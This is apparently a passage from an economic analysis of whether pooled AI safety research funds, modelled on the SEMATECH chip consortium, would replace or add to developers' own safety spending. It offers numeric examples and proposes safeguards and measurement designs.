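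The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The project began in 2025 and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon support it, along with charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

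OpenAI described this grant, worth $7.5 million, as support for research that people outside the leading developers can do, and said it also invests heavily in its own safety research. The Alignment Project's published terms do not require the companies that fund it to maintain their own safety research. The project's future income is also uncertain. In February, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that a second round would follow later that year, but the institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

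AI developers began to cooperate more closely in the summer of 2026. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI also confirmed that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to press reports cited by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they hope to open it by early 2027 as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors.

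The authority would be a self-regulator, not a research fund. But its organisers were still debating whether it should also test models, according to a Chinese news report by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If it did, developers might drop some of their own tests, as SEMATECH's members could when the consortium ran tests for them.

Six American companies made a broader set of promises when they signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It comes closer to requiring companies to keep up safety work than the two funds' terms do, but a company can accept controls and audits and still cut its safety research.

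None of these arrangements shows how the joint money compares with developers' own safety budgets. The Forum's annual report gives the Forum's income but not what its members spend on safety or how many safety staff they employ. A useful comparison would also need one definition of safety research for all companies, because a company can count training a model to refuse dangerous requests as either safety research or ordinary product work. As a rough illustration of scale, if one safety researcher costs $750,000 a year in pay and computing, OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project would pay for ten researchers for one year.

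### A proposal for "a SEMATECH for AI"

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls for "a SEMATECH for AI" in The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*. He wants a consortium to fund basic AI research that the market neglects, including new ways to test models. It would share its results widely, reduce duplicated effort at developers, universities and non-profits, and close when its work was done.

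These aims could move members' spending in opposite directions. Research the market neglects adds to what members already do, whereas removing duplication lets them do less. Frazier doesn't discuss the effect on members' own budgets. Most of the proposal concerns keeping America ahead, so safety would be only one of the consortium's subjects.

Frazier also overstates how well SEMATECH paid off by comparing $300 million in savings at Intel with "cumulative" payments of $17 million. Irwin and Klenow's source gives $17 million as Intel's annual payment. Writers on AI do not seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from SEMATECH, that members of a consortium may cut their own research.

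### Five developers and one pool

Suppose five developers each spend 100 units a year on safety research. Each then pays 10 into a pool, giving it 50 to spend. Each developer can use 60 per cent of the pool's research in place of its own, so it receives the equivalent of 30 units. By Irwin and Klenow's formula for effective research, each developer now needs only 70 units of its own to know as much as before. Including dues, each spends 80, so the five together spend 400 instead of 500.

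In this example, total spending falls whenever a developer can use more than a fifth of the pool's research, because it paid for a fifth. SEMATECH had fourteen members and a matching subsidy, so its threshold was only 1/28. Members of a small pool without public money must therefore be able to use a much larger share of its research before the pool lowers their spending.

Developers might also keep their total safety budgets the same and pay the dues out of them. Three of the five companies that answered Irwin and Klenow's poll said their total research spending had not changed. In the example, each developer would then do 90 units of its own research and receive 30 from the pool, for 120 units of effective research.

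The result changes if the pool's research complements the developers' own. Suppose each developer has rejected a project to monitor its AI agents because it would cost 40 and be worth only 35 to the company. The pool then builds tools that cut the project's cost to 20. With dues of 10, each developer pays 30 for something worth 35, so all five go ahead. Each developer's spending rises from 100 to 130, and the total rises from 500 to 650. Even if the tools also replaced 15 units of each developer's existing work, the total would still rise to 575.

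A pool can also pay for research that each developer would rather leave to the others. A method for detecting deception in any AI model might cost 50 and be worth 15 to each of the five developers. None would pay for it alone, but all of them gain if each pays 10. None of them was already funding this research, so they have none to cut. Each still spends 100 on its own work, and total spending rises from 500 to 550.

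This kind of pool is fragile if it publishes its results, because every developer would like to be the one that stays out and uses the method without paying. If one did, the other four would still find it worth paying 12.5 each. If a second left, the remaining three would have to pay 16.7 each for something worth 15, and the pool would collapse.

| What happens | Own research, each | Own research plus dues, each | All five together |
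|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| The pool replaces own research | 70 | 80 | 400 |
| The pool replaces own research, but budgets stay the same | 90 | 100 | 500 |
| The pool makes a new project worthwhile | 120 | 130 | 650 |
| The pool pays for work that all had neglected | 100 | 110 | 550 |

Actual grants probably replace some of the companies' own research and add to the total in other cases. Every developer of frontier models has reason to test them for dangerous knowledge of viruses, and one good set of questions can serve them all, so SecureBio's test may well have replaced work inside the companies. OpenAI directed its money for the Alignment Project towards research that outsiders can pursue, which is less likely to replace the company's own work.

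### Where the comparison with chips holds and where it fails

A chip maker that dropped useful research suffered the lower yields and lost sales itself, but when an AI developer drops useful safety research, much of the harm may fall on other people. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Many researchers would give a much lower figure, but even a small chance of human extinction far outweighs any loss that a company's own accounts could show.

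Suppose that spending 10 more on safety research would prevent expected harm of 100, of which only 5 would fall on the developer. The research is worth ten times its cost, but the developer would lose 5 by doing it. Developers who budget this way spend too little even before any pool exists. If a pool then lets each developer spend 20 less without losing knowledge, the public is as safe as before but misses the benefit of putting that 20 into more safety research. Irwin and Klenow's argument that companies need no subsidy to share research therefore applies only partly to AI safety. Developers may need no help to stop repeating one another's tests, but they need some outside pressure or money to do as much safety research as the public would want.

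The comparison with SEMATECH works better for research that customers will pay for. A company that sells AI agents to banks loses business if the agents make serious mistakes, so it has its own reasons to make them reliable.

Developers also suffer from one another's accidents, which can bring new laws or turn the public against the whole industry. Each therefore gains when its rivals do more safety research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms whose research benefits their rivals enough will spend more on it when they plan it together. A developer that sells its models as unusually safe has the opposite interest, because it loses that advantage if its rivals catch up.

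In the same family of models, which Flamm and Wang review, firms that share results but set their research budgets separately end up with the least knowledge, because each can rely on the others' work. This could apply to the Forum's information-sharing agreement, since members share findings but the Forum's published terms contain no agreed research budgets. The models concern research that helps firms compete, so they may not fit warnings about break-ins, which a company will usually look for anyway to protect itself. They fit expensive long-term research better.

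SEMATECH's members had worked in secret, so they had a lot of duplicated work to cut. AI developers already publish part of their safety research, so they can avoid repeating that part without a pool. Suppose developers each pay dues of 10 into a pool of 50, and publication has already removed so much duplication that each can use only 20 per cent of the pool's research in place of its own. Each developer would then cut its own work by 10, and its total spending would stay the same.

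More duplication probably remains in work that is too sensitive to publish. The Forum's guidance on biological risks sorts test results into those that companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts and those they should keep to themselves. Some of the tests themselves are just as sensitive. The AI Safety Fund paid for about 1,000 prompts on dangerous bacteria, for example, but the Forum was still reviewing whether it was safe to release them. Developers that can't read one another's tests may all be writing similar ones.

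Some of that repetition is useful. Under Irwin and Klenow's formula, a second test counts as a waste if it gives the same answer as the first, but in safety research a second test can expose an error. Suppose a test overlooks a dangerous ability in one model out of five. If two teams design their tests separately and their errors are unrelated, both tests overlook it in only one model out of 25. Real teams have similar training and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. But if all five developers rely on one test, a flaw in it could make them all miss the same danger. Webre had a similar worry about SEMATECH.

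In the five-developer example, each company drops 30 units of its own research because it believes the pool has replaced them. If half of those units were valuable as independent checks, the pool has replaced only 15. The company's effective research has dropped from 100 units to 85, and it may not notice.

Repeating tests in secret is a poor way to catch errors. If five developers test for the same danger and none shares its results, nobody learns when two of the tests disagree. A pool could pay two separate teams to study the same question and publish both answers. This would be a better check than five secret tests and would require three fewer.

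AI developers might also use the savings differently from chip makers. A chip maker could put them into better products without raising safety concerns, but an AI developer might spend them on making its models more capable, which can create new dangers. The direct effect on capabilities would probably be modest. If a developer spends 1,000 units on capabilities and 100 on safety, moving 20 units from safety to capabilities raises capability spending by only 2 per cent but cuts safety spending by 20 per cent. The safety research it gives up therefore matters more than the capability research it gains.

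Shared safety research could speed up new models in another way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune in September 2026 that the company could not push much further on capabilities without progress on monitoring and aligning its models. If safety problems are holding a developer back, solving them more cheaply will let it move on sooner, even if it shifts no money from safety to capabilities. That may be good if the solutions work, but it is bad if a shared test merely helps developers get through their release checks faster.

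### For and against a large pool

A large pool makes the most sense where experts are scarce. Few people can judge whether an AI model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, and five developers competing to hire them mostly raise their pay. One shared team could write a better test than five incomplete teams could. Developers could also lend staff to the pool, as SEMATECH's members did, although they might fear that these researchers would reveal secrets about unreleased models.

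American antitrust law may stop AI developers from trying to pool safety research. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and pooled resources could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that companies may hold back for fear of an investigation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI development would need government support. According to Kitson, a proposal in Congress would exempt companies that share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. As described, the exemption would leave out most joint research on alignment. SEMATECH's supporters relied on the 1984 law that partly protects registered research consortia, and a joint safety laboratory might do the same. An agreement to slow down or delay products would be much harder to defend.

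Lehane thinks safety is important enough for developers to cooperate without waiting for an exemption, and points to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison leaves out the legal safety standards that airlines and aircraft makers must also meet, which keep a company from using what it learns from rivals as a reason to aim lower. The White House accord is voluntary, and AI developers still decide for themselves how much safety research is enough. Sharing research can help them reach that level for less money, but it gives them no reason to raise it.

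Critics of a large pool could argue that it would let companies publicize their contributions while cutting their own safety research unnoticed. A developer could announce a $10 million gift to a joint fund while leaving twenty posts on its own safety team unfilled, and few people outside the company would know about the posts. Irwin and Klenow's estimate for SEMATECH gives this worry some support. Cuts could also be more likely because frontier developers are similar companies with similar products. In Sakakibara's Japanese data, spending fell in consortia whose members all came from one industry.

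However, the evidence from SEMATECH is too uncertain to justify rejecting a pool, and nobody has shown that members ended up knowing less. The existing AI funds also pay outsiders, often for work that developers might not do themselves. A fund that paid joint teams of developers' own staff would be more like SEMATECH, and so more likely to replace research the developers would otherwise do themselves. SEMATECH's record is a good reason to set conditions on a large pool of that kind before it starts.

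### Conditions that could protect safety research

A pool can discourage safety research if it bases dues on what each member spends on safety. If dues were 10 per cent of a developer's safety budget, every $100 of safety research would cost it $110, and it could lower its dues by doing less. SEMATECH avoided this problem by charging a percentage of sales. A safety pool could charge a percentage of AI revenue, with a minimum so that companies can't get the results while paying almost nothing. But SEMATECH's minimum weighed most on small firms, so an AI pool should keep its own low. At 0.1 per cent, a developer with $20 billion in AI revenue would pay $20 million and one with $100 million would pay $100,000.

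Members should also commit for several years. The Forum asks for three years of financial support, while SEMATECH's members promised four and then had to give two years' notice before leaving. Without such a commitment, a developer could leave after any bad quarter, and a pool that pays for neglected research can collapse when only two members leave.

Government matching funds could make the cuts larger. In the first version of the five-developer example, a government that matched the dues would double the pool to 100. Each developer could then use 60 units of the pool's research, cut its own to 40 and spend only 50 including dues. Together they would spend 250, compared with 400 without the match. Taxpayers would contribute another 50, paying for research that the developers had been willing to fund themselves. Total spending would be 300, for the same knowledge that once cost 500.

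A government could avoid this by matching only increases. Suppose a developer had been spending 100 on safety, and the government paid into the pool an amount equal to any rise in the developer's total safety spending, including dues. If the developer kept its own research at 100 and paid dues of 10, the government would add 10, but it would add nothing if the developer cut its total to 80. Developers might cut their budgets just before the scheme began to make later increases look larger, so the government would have to measure increases against spending from before it announced the scheme.

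A pledge to maintain spending would be simpler. If all five developers kept their own research at 100 and paid dues on top, they would spend 550 in total, and each would have effective research of 130. If each promised only to keep its total spending at 100, including dues, its own research would fall to 90 and its effective research would be 120. The weaker pledge may be the better one to start with because it costs developers nothing extra, so more of them would sign it, and it still turns the savings from the pool into more safety research. Under either pledge, developers should be free to move people away from tests that the pool has made unnecessary.

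A pledge to spend a fixed sum on safety would soon mean little in an industry that grows this quickly. If a developer's whole research budget doubled, it could keep its promise while safety's share of the budget halved. A pledge to maintain safety's share would avoid that problem, but the share can fall even in a year when safety spending rises, just as SEMATECH members' research intensity could fall when their sales grew. Developers should therefore report both the sum and the share. They could also appear to keep a promise by relabelling product work as safety research, which only someone with access to the company could detect. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Such evaluators, or the auditors that the planned Standards Authority would certify, could check how safety staff spend their time.

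Publishing the results would benefit smaller developers, universities and the public. It would also weaken companies' reason to pay, as SEMATECH found when it let non-members buy improved machines without waiting. Compulsory dues can't solve this on their own, because a company can avoid them by not joining. The pool could give members early access to the results and a say in what it studies. A short delay in publishing might be acceptable for a new research tool, but not for a warning about a flaw that could hurt people.

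The researchers also need control over what they publish, because a study that finds a developer's safety method doesn't work could embarrass the companies that paid for it. OpenAI accepted such a condition in November 2026, when it gave $2 million to a research network on AI and children. The network's teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Negative results would be especially useful in a safety pool, since they would stop other developers from relying on the same faulty method. But the pool would have to share research that could help someone cause harm, such as the prompts on bacteria, only with people it trusts.

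### What a test of the effect would need

Irwin and Klenow had to use company accounts that did not separate SEMATECH dues from spending on members' own research, and they had no usable figures for most of the founding companies. A pool for AI safety research could avoid these problems if developers agreed on what to record before it started.

Each developer would report its spending on safety, its safety staff and the computing power they use, broken down by subject, with payments to outside funds listed separately. It would report the same figures for all its research, to show whether money had moved to capabilities. Auditors could keep each developer's figures confidential and publish only totals. The records should go back at least three years, to show whether spending was already rising or falling. For a pool that grew out of the current talks, the baseline should end before the summer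 of 2026, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic started working together. Developers could also give the auditors their planned safety budgets for the next two years before learning which subjects the pool will cover, as some evidence of what they would have done without it.

Spending alone would not show whether safety research had improved, so the test would also need measures of output. Researchers could count how many dangerous weaknesses outside testers find in each new model, measure how long the developer takes to fix them, and check whether other teams can reproduce the developer's safety findings. The number of published papers would be a poor measure, because a pool that requires its members to publish would raise that number even if nobody learned anything new.

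The small number of companies would still make a pool's effect on research spending hard to estimate. The six SEMATECH members in the sample were already too few for precise estimates, and there are not many more frontier AI developers than that. If nearly all of them joined a pool, no similar companies would remain for comparison.

The effect of a pool on its members' spending would be easier to detect by comparing research subjects instead of companies. Suppose the pool lists ten areas of safety research and draws five of them by lot to fund first. Each developer had been spending 10 units on each area. The pool spends 10 units on each of its five areas, of which a developer can use 6, so the developer cuts its own work there from 10 to 4 and leaves the other areas alone. Its own research falls from 100 to 70, as in the original example, but researchers can now look for a 60 per cent drop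 in five areas, which is much easier to detect than a 30 per cent drop in one total. Because the areas are drawn by lot, the pool also can't have chosen ones where developers were about to cut back anyway. There are 252 ways to draw five areas from ten, so researchers could check how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

This comparison would be misleading if developers moved money from one area to another. A developer might save 30 units in the pool's five areas, pay 10 in dues and spend the remaining 20 on the other five, raising each of those from 10 to 14. The two sets would differ by 10 units per area, although the developer's total safety spending, including dues, had not changed. Researchers would need the totals as well as the figures for each area to distinguish this shift from a real cut.
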